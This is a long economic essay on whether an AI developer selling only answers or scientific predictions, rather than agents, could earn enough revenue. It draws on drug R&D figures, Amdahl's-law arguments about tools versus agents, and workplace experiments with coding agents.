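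Prices for the best models have fallen much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Opus 5.5 costs a little over a quarter of that, and it is a far better model. Customers evidently pay extra for the best model. But for many questions, a better model eventually makes no difference, which is a problem for a company selling only answers. If a cheap model already explains a tax form correctly, the customer gains nothing from an expensive one. Customers keep paying for quality longer with agents, because small errors accumulate over a long task.

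The usual reply is that brand, trust, accuracy and proprietary data protect prices. ChatGPT is the best evidence that brand does. Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023, and its subscriber numbers kept rising while the cost of a fixed level of performance collapsed. People seem to pay for a familiar product that improves every few months, without thinking about the price of a token. But brand gave OpenAI less protection with its newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below its internal target at the end of November, partly because early testers disliked the model. The shortfall covers agents as well as answers.

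Perplexity, an AI search company, was also well known, and in 2024 it burned around $65 million of cash on revenue of $34 million, according to *AI valuations are verging on the unhinged* (2025). The same article reports that AI startups often lose more than 20% of their customers in a year, while established software companies often lost less than 5%. Accuracy alone probably doesn't hold customers for long, since the cost of matching any lead in accuracy falls at the rate Epoch AI measured.

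Proprietary data helps only if the AI cannot work out the answers without it. Chegg, a homework-help company, owned a huge library of worked solutions to textbook problems and sold access by subscription. Its revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was 43% lower than a year earlier. Students could get similar solutions from ChatGPT for nothing, because a good model can solve a textbook problem it has never seen. (Chegg also lost visitors when Google began putting AI answers at the top of its search results.)

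Thomson Reuters did better over the same period. Its revenue grew in 2024, and its operating profit before depreciation was about 38% of revenue. A model can't work out how a court ruled last week by reasoning alone, and Westlaw's editors also record which older rulings still stand. Investors are not sure this will last. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX each fell more than 10% in a day in February 2026, after Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Cowork, its office agent.

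These cases support the middle estimate for subscriptions better than the high one, and they cast doubt on whether an AI developer could reach the high estimate for professional answers. Companies like Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg own most of the data that justifies high prices in law and finance. A developer would have to license it, and the owners would want a large share of the revenue.

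## What could a company selling only scientific predictions earn?

A company without agents could also sell scientific predictions. A drug company might pay to learn which molecules will block a protein, and a battery maker might pay to learn which compounds will stay stable. Chip, chemical and energy companies have similar questions, and so do government-funded universities and laboratories. One successful seller might earn about $6 billion a year from all these customers around 2031, or a little over $20 billion if nearly everything went well. Royalties on new drugs could add to that, but mostly from the late 2030s on.

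### How much the world spends on research

World spending on research and development (R&D) may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries. That figure adjusts for price differences between countries, which puts Chinese R&D spending about level with American spending. But a seller is paid at market exchange rates, and at those rates China spends about half as much as the United States. Using market rates for just China and the European Union lowers the world total to about $3.1 trillion.

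Businesses carry out 73% of the R&D in OECD countries. Public funders are weaker potential customers because government research budgets in the OECD fell 4.1% in real terms in 2024, and the nine countries with figures for 2025 cut theirs by more than 5%.

Drug companies are the most obvious customers. BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024* puts their R&D spending that year at nearly $288 billion, but only a small part of that could go to predictions. In a survey of US drug companies in EFPIA's *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), clinical trials took 44.6% of R&D spending, and laboratory and animal work before trials seems to have taken about 15%. If the split is similar worldwide, trials cost about $128 billion a year and the earlier work about $43 billion. Most of this pays for hospitals, chemists, equipment and animals, which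 a drug company needs however good its predictions are.

A prediction can be worth more than the laboratory work it replaces if it stops a trial that would have failed. Phase III trials, the large final tests of whether a drug works, take 27.4% of spending, or about $79 billion a year. In the 2010s, about 42% of the drugs that entered Phase III failed there. If failed trials account for the same share of Phase III spending, they cost $33 billion a year, and a system that identified half of them in advance would save about $17 billion a year. At a fee of 10% of the savings, all sellers together would earn $1.7 billion a year. They might be able to charge more, but a drug company won't quickly abandon ten years of work because of a computer's prediction.

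### How customers pay for a discovery

Sellers of predictions can charge for their software, for each answer, or for what eventually comes of the answer.

| Form of payment | What the customer pays for | When the seller gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| License | Use of the software, usually for a year | At the start |
| Fee per query | Each prediction | Within weeks |
| Milestone payment | A stage the project reaches, such as a first trial or approval | Often 1 to 12 years later |
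| Royalty | A percentage of the product's sales | After approval, often 12 years later or more |
| Own drug pipeline | The finished drug, or the rights to an unfinished one | After approval, or earlier if the company sells the rights |

The last three pay late because they depend on trials and regulators. EFPIA puts the average time from first making a new drug to selling it at 12 to 13 years. A patent lasts 20 years, so a company that patents the drug at the start has seven or eight years of protected sales, plus an extension of up to five. A molecule designed in 2026 would therefore earn its first royalties around 2038.

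Payments that depend on a drug's approval are worth far less than their face value, because most drugs fail and the rest take years to win approval. About 8% of the drugs that entered trials in the 2010s won approval. Suppose a customer promises $100 million if a drug now entering trials wins approval in ten years. With an 8% chance of success and a 10% yearly discount for the wait, the promise is worth about $3 million today.

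Deals with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company controlled by Google's parent Alphabet, show how drug companies split payment between upfront fees and later milestones. In January 2024, Eli Lilly paid it $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion in milestones, while Novartis paid $37.5 million and promised up to $1.2 billion, according to BioSpace. The upfront fees were less than 3% of the deals' combined potential value. Isomorphic had no revenue and lost £60 million in 2023, the year before the payments arrived, Sifted reports.

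Isomorphic's upfront prices were good by industry standards. *World preview 2026* (Senior, 2026) reports that drug companies paid almost $5 billion upfront in 123 licensing deals in the first four months of 2026. That averages about $40 million per deal, which is about what Lilly and Novartis each paid for drugs that Isomorphic had yet to design. At the same pace, upfront payments across the industry would total about $15 billion a year, so even a company that won a fifth of them would collect only $3 billion.

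Schrödinger, a US company that sells software for simulating molecules, is better evidence of what licenses can earn. It earned about $180 million from software in 2024, more than 30 years after its founding. It also owned part of Nimbus, a drug developer that used its software. When the Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion for one of Nimbus's experimental drugs in 2023, Schrödinger received about $147 million, almost as much as it earned from software that year.

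Chip designers pay much more for prediction software. Synopsys and Cadence, whose programs predict how a chip will behave before anyone manufactures it, had combined revenue of about $10.8 billion in 2024, some of it from hardware and ready-made parts of designs. Chip companies can check these predictions within months, and a mistake can waste tens of millions of dollars, so they have reason to keep paying for accuracy.

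### What one seller might earn

The table estimates yearly revenue for one company. The budgets for drug companies and public funders are based on the figures above. The shares and the budget for the other industries are rough guesses.

| Source of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug companies: research budget × share spent on predictions × company's share of the market | $288 billion × 0.5% × 20% = $0.3 billion | $350 billion × 2% × 30% = $2.1 billion | $400 billion × 5% × 40% = $8 billion |
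| Chip, materials, chemical and energy companies: same calculation | $400 billion × 0.5% × 20% = $0.4 billion | $450 billion × 2% × 30% = $2.7 billion | $500 billion × 5% × 40% = $10 billion |
| Universities and public laboratories: same calculation | $500 billion × 0.1% × 20% = $0.1 billion | $550 billion × 0.5% × 30% = $0.8 billion | $600 billion × 2% × 40% = $4.8 billion |
| Total around 2031 | about $0.8 billion | about $5.6 billion | about $23 billion |
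| Later royalties: world drug sales × share that began with the company's predictions × royalty rate | none | $2 trillion × 2% × 5% = $2 billion | $2 trillion × 10% × 10% = $20 billion |

The middle case is not especially pessimistic, since it assumes drug companies spend $7 billion a year on predictions from all sellers, almost 40 times Schrödinger's software revenue. But its $5.6 billion is only about 1.5% of the $387 billion that Anthropic's IPO price requires. Selling answers as well would not be enough, because even the high estimates for answers and predictions, including royalties, add up to about $267 billion, less than the $322 billion that OpenAI's proposed valuation requires.

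Owning drugs is the only option here that could earn much more. Senior predicts that tirzepatide, the ingredient in Lilly's diabetes and obesity drugs, will sell more than $70 billion a year by 2032. A company that discovered and owned one drug like that would earn over ten times the middle estimate. But it would then be a drug company and would have to fund trials. EFPIA cites an estimated cost of about $3.3 billion for each new drug that reaches the market.

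Senior values all the world's experimental drugs at about $1.26 trillion, after allowing for development time and the chance of failure. That is less than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its IPO. The drug total isn't an upper limit, because it leaves out drugs that AI has yet to discover. But an investor would need to expect AI to discover an enormous number of successful drugs to pay Anthropic's price for a drug-design company.

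### Why social value and revenue diverge

A discovery can earn its discoverer almost nothing even if it is very valuable to the world. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, used its Nobel Prize-winning system AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, and released them for anyone to use for free. DeepMind could have charged for access, but nobody can patent the shape of a natural protein, and a rival could have made similar predictions. A new molecule is easier to protect, which is one reason drug design attracts more money than most other scientific prediction.

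*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators. Nordhaus assumed that an innovation lowers the cost of producing something. The innovator would keep the whole saving as profit if prices stayed the same, while customers would get all of it if competitors copied the idea at once and prices fell. He used US data on productivity, prices and profits from 1948 to 2001 to estimate where the economy lay between these extremes.

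Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain to society, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. Society keeps gaining after the profit fades, so the innovator's share of the total gain is smaller, about 2.2% by his estimate. These figures are consistent if future gains are discounted by about 9% a year, because 7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) is about 2.2%.

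The 2.2% can't serve directly as a capture share, the fraction of a product's value that its seller receives as revenue, because Nordhaus measured only profit above the normal return on capital, while revenue also has to cover costs. His average also includes many improvements that nobody could patent or sell, so patented drugs should capture a larger share. But a company selling predictions receives only part of the drug maker's revenue. If a drug is worth $100 billion to patients and its maker earns $20 billion in sales, a 5% royalty would pay the prediction company $1 billion, or 1% of the drug's value.

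### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from outside research, regardless of who captures it. US labor productivity, the output from an hour of work, grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and about as much to public R&D, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

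The market for automating labor in general is also much larger than the market for automating R&D. Erdil and Barnett calculate that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor. They estimate that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. An AI developer seeking revenue should therefore automate ordinary office work before it builds a highly capable assistant for biologists.

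They also doubt that AI can automate research early. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, such as writing articles and grant applications, require abstract reasoning alone. The others, such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies, require physical work, coordination or long-term planning. They argue that by the time AI could do all these tasks, it could do most other jobs too. Both men went on to co-found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they now have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

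The usual objection is that an idea that raises output this year keeps raising it every year after. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compare the cost of a year's research with the lasting gain. If research costs 2.7% of output and produces growth of 1.8%, then at a discount rate of 5% the permanent gain is worth 1.8 ÷ 5, or 36% of a year's output, about 13 times what the research cost. After allowing for delays and for the investment needed to put ideas to use, they still find it hard to estimate a return below $4 per dollar spent.

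Jones and Summers credit research with nearly all growth in output per person, a claim Erdil and Barnett dispute. But even with Epoch AI's figure of 0.4% for research's contribution to growth, instead of 1.8%, the same calculation gives about $3 in benefits for each dollar spent on research. Research can therefore be an excellent investment for society even if it accounts for only a small part of growth.

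A better objection to using these historical figures is that they measure the effect of research when trained researchers were scarce and expensive. If AI makes that kind of thinking nearly free, companies and governments could do far more of it, and research's past contribution would be a poor guide to its future one. Erdil and Barnett answer that research also needs equipment, data and experiments, which don't get cheaper at the same rate.

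Jones and Summers's estimate of social returns is high partly because the benefits spread to people who never pay the researcher, so a high social return doesn't imply a high return for shareholders in AI companies. Those wider benefits are a good reason for governments to fund research or offer prizes for it, and such funding could support a non-agentic developer.

### What the mathematics results change

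AI made progress in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 that few people had expected so soon. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI published proofs that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and two major problems in optimization. These results are evidence against any forecast in which AI only helps with routine parts of research. But they fit Erdil and Barnett's division of tasks fairly well, since pure mathematics is almost entirely abstract reasoning.

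None of these results needed a system that could act on the outside world, because a proof is a piece of text. How many needed an autonomous agent in a weaker sense depends on how "agent" is defined. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. A system that spends hours trying approaches and running a proof checker, without anyone approving the steps, is pursuing a task on its own, even if it can't affect anything outside its computer. Several of the results probably involved work of this kind.

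A company without agents might still be able to produce such proofs by running a predictor in a loop with a proof checker. The loop would be relatively safe if its only action were to check a proof.

A theorem earns almost no revenue. OpenAI published its results, so anyone can use them. Keeping them secret would probably not have worked for long. Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A company could earn more by using similar methods to improve a customer's chip design or delivery routes, because the customer pays to solve its own problem.

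### Experiments and trials as the bottleneck

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a computer can verify a proposed mathematical answer at negligible cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system that proposes a million proofs can find the one that works in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test a million proposed drugs.

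In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect laboratory work to become the main limit on AI-driven science as ideas come to cost almost nothing to generate. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug was already doubling about every nine years, despite better computers. Trials also need volunteers, whose number is limited, and AI could make recruitment harder if it leads to treatments for narrower groups of patients.

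An AI system can only partly get around the bottleneck by analyzing old data or running simulations. Old data, such as health records, mostly shows which things occur together, but a drug company needs to know what its drug causes. Simulations are often crude approximations of real bodies and materials. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both methods to filter which experiments to run. A company selling predictions offers this kind of filter, and the price it can charge is limited because the customer still has to pay for the experiment.

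Early trial results suggest that the filters work for some problems. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the rate for similar companies without AI. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, they did no better than drugs from the companies without AI. Most of the companies using AI used it to design a molecule against a known biological target. AI may therefore be better at making safe drugs than at finding out what causes a disease, but the sample is small and too few of the drugs have finished Phase III to analyze.

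Passing Phase I more often is still valuable. If the industry's rate is about 52%, as it was in the 2010s, and drugs pass the later phases at the usual rates, a 75% pass rate raises a drug's overall chance of approval from about 8% to 11.5%. But a higher pass rate doesn't make development faster. Trials took longer in 2025, and the gaps between them grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Isomorphic also moved its target for starting human trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, Quartz (2026) reports.

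A system that predicts but doesn't run the laboratory loses time between experiments. Suppose a test takes one day. An agent controlling laboratory robots could run 365 rounds in a year, each based on the last result, while a team that reviews new predictions once a week would run 52. This delay is a serious disadvantage in materials science or early drug design, but in a two-year clinical trial, waiting a week for a person to decide the next step adds about 1% to its length.

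The seller may also lose the results of experiments that test its predictions. Results from failed experiments help to train a better model, but they belong to whoever ran the experiments. When Merck hired Isomorphic to design cancer drugs in November, Merck agreed to provide data for the design system and took responsibility for trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). A seller can ask for the results in its contracts, but drug companies guard them closely.

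These disadvantages help explain why Isomorphic is trying to do more than sell predictions. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the company wants to move from building models to bringing medicines to trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says it also combines its prediction models with "proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems, so even the best-known company in this market uses agents.

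A company without agents could also develop its own drugs by hiring people to run the laboratory and the trials. It would keep the experimental results and all the revenue from any drug that succeeded. But each drug would take billions of dollars and more than a decade, and most of that money would go to trials, which cost about the same with or without agents.

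## Can buyers save labor with tools that never act on their own?

A company that sells answers or predictions could earn more than the estimates above if customers used its products to do the same work with fewer people. Those customers could pay the company some of the wages they saved, even though its AI never took an action. But the argument that investors' money commits developers to agents depends on the assumption that only systems that act can earn money by replacing labor.

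Buyers can save labor with tools that never act on their own. If a tool halves the time a job takes, an employer with a fixed amount of work needs half as many people. But agents can often save more, and their advantage grows as AI improves.

### How many hours each one saves

Suppose an analyst spends 10 hours on a report, six of them reading and drafting and four interviewing colleagues and entering figures into the company's systems. A tool that answers questions makes the reading and drafting ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other work. The report now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 hours instead of 10.

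An agent could instead do the whole job and leave the analyst one hour of review. If one run in five fails and the analyst has to redo the 10-hour job by hand, the analyst's average time rises to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 hours.

A department of 100 analysts who write only such reports could do the same work with 46 people using the tool, or 30 using the agent. If an analyst costs $50 an hour, the tool saves $270 of labor per report and the agent saves $350, before the cost of the AI. The tool, which never acts on its own, therefore provides 77% of the agent's labor savings.

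Suppose a task takes T hours, and the tool speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s. Suppose also that an agent needs r hours of review and that its run fails with probability p.

Time with the tool = T × (1 − f + f/s)

Time with the agent = r + p × T

The tool takes less of the analyst's time than the agent does when the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than 1 − f + f/s − r/T. In this example the threshold is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, so the tool is better if the agent fails more than 36% of the time.

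| Case | Hours with the tool | Hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Tool speeds up nine of the ten hours | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Review takes three hours | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Agent fails two runs in five | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Agent fails two runs in five, and the analyst redoes them with the tool | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Tool works instantly on its six hours | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Agent fails one run in fifty and needs 15 minutes of review | 4.6 | 0.45 |

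A buyer who owns both products would redo failed runs with the tool rather than by hand, so the agent is worth trying first unless it fails more than 78% of the time. Tools compete best when the buyer can't tolerate a failed run or can't recognize one. Suppose the analyst misses one failed run in ten. With the agent, each report then takes 2.8 hours and has a 2% chance of containing an error that nobody catches. If repairing such an error takes more than 90 hours, the tool is better, assuming that analysts who use it don't make similar mistakes. Repairing a wrong bank transfer might easily take that long, but fixing a clumsy paragraph would not.

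The formula also leaves out the time spent explaining the task and fitting the result into other work. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the work that people accept with all the effort behind it, including the effort to specify, supervise, correct and integrate it. In the starting example, another 1.6 hours spent on instructions would cancel the agent's advantage.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarizes an economic model in which machines do most tasks and people move into monitoring and verifying that work. Better software can make this supervision faster even if the agents stay the same. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for programmers who supervise several coding agents at once. With it, programmers finished an average of 5.69 of six assigned tasks, compared with 4.19 without it, and took about two and a half minutes less.

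### Why the advantage of agents grows

The best-known argument that tools will lose to agents is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining part comes to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

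In the report example, four hours of the analyst's work remain no matter how good the tool becomes, so the tool can make the analyst at most 2.5 times as productive. The agent doesn't have this limit, and if each report takes 15 minutes to review and one in fifty fails, it makes the analyst 22 times as productive.

People may also start to make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. At first, players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

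Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a battery fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Choosing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the system picks each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved in a similar way. It reached a professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

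Gwern's argument about learning is a good reason for developers to let a system make choices during training, but it doesn't follow that they must sell an agent. In AlphaGo's famous matches, a DeepMind employee placed its stones. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, and a product that only answers questions can make those choices. However, a system rewarded during training for reaching goals may learn to pursue goals through its answers. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid this kind of training, so Gwern's argument is more of a problem for Scientist AI than for answering products in general.

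In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much growth the economy would lose if AI were limited to tools. He simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only helps people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace workers and researchers. On average, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World and ended up three to four times as large as in Tool World. A few simulations with explosive growth raise those averages. The median gap was 2.6 points, which would make the economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

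The direction of Sytsma's result follows largely from his assumptions. In his model, the number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. He also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of agents. His estimate shows how much Amdahl's law could matter if it applied to a whole economy, but it isn't independent evidence that the law does apply.

### What the advocates of tools defend

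The best-known alternatives to general agents still let some AI systems act. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Together they could automate almost anything, including the development of new services. Some of these services would be agents, but nobody would need a single system that pursues broad goals of its own.

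Drexler accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand "tactical" decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, to AI systems. But he expects people to keep strategic decisions, where there is more time and the goals are harder to state. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from quickly. In design work, he thinks human oversight adds value because finding out what the customer wants is part of the job.

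This answer to Gwern is convincing when the user is a chief executive choosing a strategy, but much less so when the user is a clerk processing 200 claims a day. Most payroll spending goes to routine work, where the employer wants to stop paying for the few minutes a person spends on each decision.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would allow systems that lack at least one of these. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, argues for the same kind of "tool AI". He told a conference in Lisbon that general AI that matches or exceeds people is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports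 that his examples of acceptable tools include AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

Tegmark's tools include self-driving cars, which replace paid drivers, so they could earn a good deal of revenue from replacing labor. Aguirre likewise writes that even if governments prevented fully general AI, AI would probably still displace a great many workers over a period of years. He also argues that companies want general AI because an employer will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, while people won't pay that much for a productivity tool. That now looks too pessimistic about tools, since large customers reportedly spend $6,000 to $24,000 a year on AI for each engineer they still employ.

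Drexler, Aguirre and Tegmark give reasons to think the world could do without general agents, but they do not show that a company selling only answers could earn as much as one whose products act. A developer that followed their advice could still sell hundreds of narrow agents.

### Helping workers instead of replacing them

Some economists argue that investors focus too much on replacing workers. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson asks what would have happened if inventors had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but no antibiotics or aircraft. He argues that most gains in living standards came from doing new things, and that machines that extend what people can do allow more of this than machines that copy people.

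Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wants AI that gives workers reliable information. Fortune (2026) reports that he described a tool that would distill the best research in a field, ignore the worst and let people question it. He also said that enormous productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence. He was speaking in June, before AI's mathematical results that autumn made such systems look nearer.

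Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, show how tools could raise output without taking over any task. In their model, productivity depends heavily on tasks that few workers can do, because these are bottlenecks for the rest of the work. A tool that helped more people do such a task could therefore be very valuable. For instance, a hospital with too few radiologists might gain more from helping other doctors read scans than from automating its reception desk.

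In *The Pinhole View of AI Value*, Beck suggests that investors prefer the labor-replacement story because the savings are easy to count. An employer can compare $1 million in salaries with $100,000 for an AI service. It is much harder to measure what a company gains if its support team answers more customers, or if it releases a product a month earlier.

These arguments don't show whether a company needs agents, because agents can help workers without replacing them, and workers can also be replaced by tools that never act on their own. If Brynjolfsson is right, AI companies can earn a lot of money that doesn't come out of wages, but some of it may still go to companies that sell agents.

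### What experiments have found

Tools that only answer questions have saved labor in real workplaces. In a 2024 experiment at Procter & Gamble, 776 employees developed new product ideas, alone or in pairs. *Work Agents* reports that individuals with an AI assistant matched pairs without one. If that held for ordinary work, one employee with a chatbot could replace two employees working without one, although developing product ideas in a workshop is a small part of anyone's job.

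Effects on everyday work have been smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and others in which customer-support staff received suggested replies during chats. Productivity rose by 15% overall, and by up to 30% among the least experienced staff. An employer could therefore handle the same number of customers with about 13% fewer staff.

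The same review describes a telemarketing experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 salespeople, in which a chatbot screened out customers who weren't interested and people dealt with the rest. Skilled salespeople benefited most, while weaker ones became slower because only the harder conversations were left. Handing over routine work can therefore change which employees are worth keeping, as well as how many.

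Early trials of coding assistants gave contradictory results, and none tested the agents of 2026. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) lists one in which programmers finished a small task 55.8% faster and another in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks. In a third, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those 16 had expected to be 24% faster, so buyers' own estimates of the time they save may be unreliable.

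The cleanest comparison of advice with delegation comes from a game, not a workplace. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person played three games with the same AI model in different roles. As an Advisor it proposed trades, as a Coach it commented on the player's own proposals, and as a Delegate it traded for the player. Players could also ignore it and act for themselves.

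44% of players chose the Advisor as their favorite and 19% chose the Delegate, but the total gains from trade rose significantly only in games with the Delegate. The model's proposals were better than the players' own in all three roles, but players who received them as advice often changed or ignored them and went back to making worse trades.

The result supports Gwern's claim that people can make a good system's output worse. It also suggests that buyers may pay for control even when it costs them money, which would help a company selling only answers. But the chips have fixed values that are available to the model, while a person in a real negotiation may reject an offer for reasons that aren't.

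Studies of software teams come closer to paid work, but they don't assign people to tools and agents at random. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared assistants built into programmers' editors with agents that work more independently. Agents meaningfully sped up only projects that had not used AI before, so the agents of 2025 apparently added little for teams that already had an assistant. The agents also made code more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks.

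Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a larger gain at Microsoft a few months later. Engineers there already had AI assistants in their editors when the company introduced two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers took engineers who began using an agent in early January and forecast their output without it, based on colleagues who used neither agent. Over about four months, the adopters completed 24% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for approval) than forecast. The 95% interval was 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading.

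This is the best evidence here that agents save labor beyond what assistants had already saved. A 24% rise in output would let Microsoft do the same work with 19% fewer engineers. That is far less than the 70% saving in the worked example, probably because engineers also spend time in meetings, planning and reviewing. If engineers spent 40% of their week writing code, they would have had to write it about twice as fast to produce this gain.

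There are three reasons for caution. Engineers who adopt a new tool in its first week might have been more productive that spring even without it, although a test with a false start date found no such effect. More pull requests do not always mean more useful software. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the agents.

Employers may not use the labor they save to cut payrolls. In *More Than Productivity?*, Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) followed 2,305 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub for 33 weeks around the release of another coding agent. Developers who delegated work to it did more exploratory work and no less routine work. A company that wants new features may prefer the extra exploratory work to layoffs, and it may pay the AI seller just as much.

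### How customers make an agent out of answers

A company that refuses to sell agents may still supply the most important part of one, because a customer can run its answering model in a loop. At each step, the customer's program only has to send the model a goal, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened, and then run the command the model picks. Commercial coding agents work in much the same way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes them as repeatedly calling programs that search, read, edit and run code, and notes that the most widely used agents run on general-purpose models by default. Even a model that has only learned to predict text can imitate an agent, as Gwern observed of OpenAI's GPT-3.

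A system like Scientist AI, which returns probabilities, would be more awkward to use this way. At each step, the customer could have another model suggest 20 commands and ask Scientist AI how likely each one is to lead to success. A 50-step task would take 1,000 questions. The resulting agent would be slow and perhaps expensive, but its estimates might be better than those of an ordinary agent.

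Such a loop can bring the model's seller a lot of revenue. If each of 50 steps requires the model to read 20,000 tokens and write 500, the task costs $4.50 at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, over 300 times the 1.4 cents that a typical single answer costs. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that the heaviest AI user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost over $1.4 million.

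The $4.50 is still tiny compared with the $350 of labor that the agent in the worked example saves. As with other automated work, if equally good models compete, the customer or the loop's maker would keep most of the difference. The loop is easy to copy, but a product that connects safely to a company's accounts and records its work is harder to build.

A model seller can lose a customer for its coding tool without necessarily losing the revenue. Soon after the study ended, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose access to Claude Code and should move to Microsoft's own Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI can run on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic may still earn something from each step. Anthropic's own agent business already depends mostly on charges for tokens, so a company that sold only a model's answers, and let customers build whatever they liked with them, could compete for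 much of the same revenue.

Such a company would probably need a model as good at choosing actions as the models its rivals train specifically for that. It would also lose most of the safety benefit of not selling agents, because its customers would run agents themselves.

### Could the seller prevent it?

A seller could ban such loops in its contracts. Large companies would mostly obey, since they have lawyers and something to lose. Others could hide the loops by spreading questions over many accounts. The seller might look for questions that arrive every few seconds and include the output of the last command, but a programmer who pastes error messages into a chatbot sends very similar questions.

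Limiting the number of questions is only partly effective. A limit of 200 a day would hardly restrict a person, but it would still allow four 50-step tasks, each of which might replace 10 hours of work. It would hinder someone trying to build an agent from Scientist AI, because one task would take five days.

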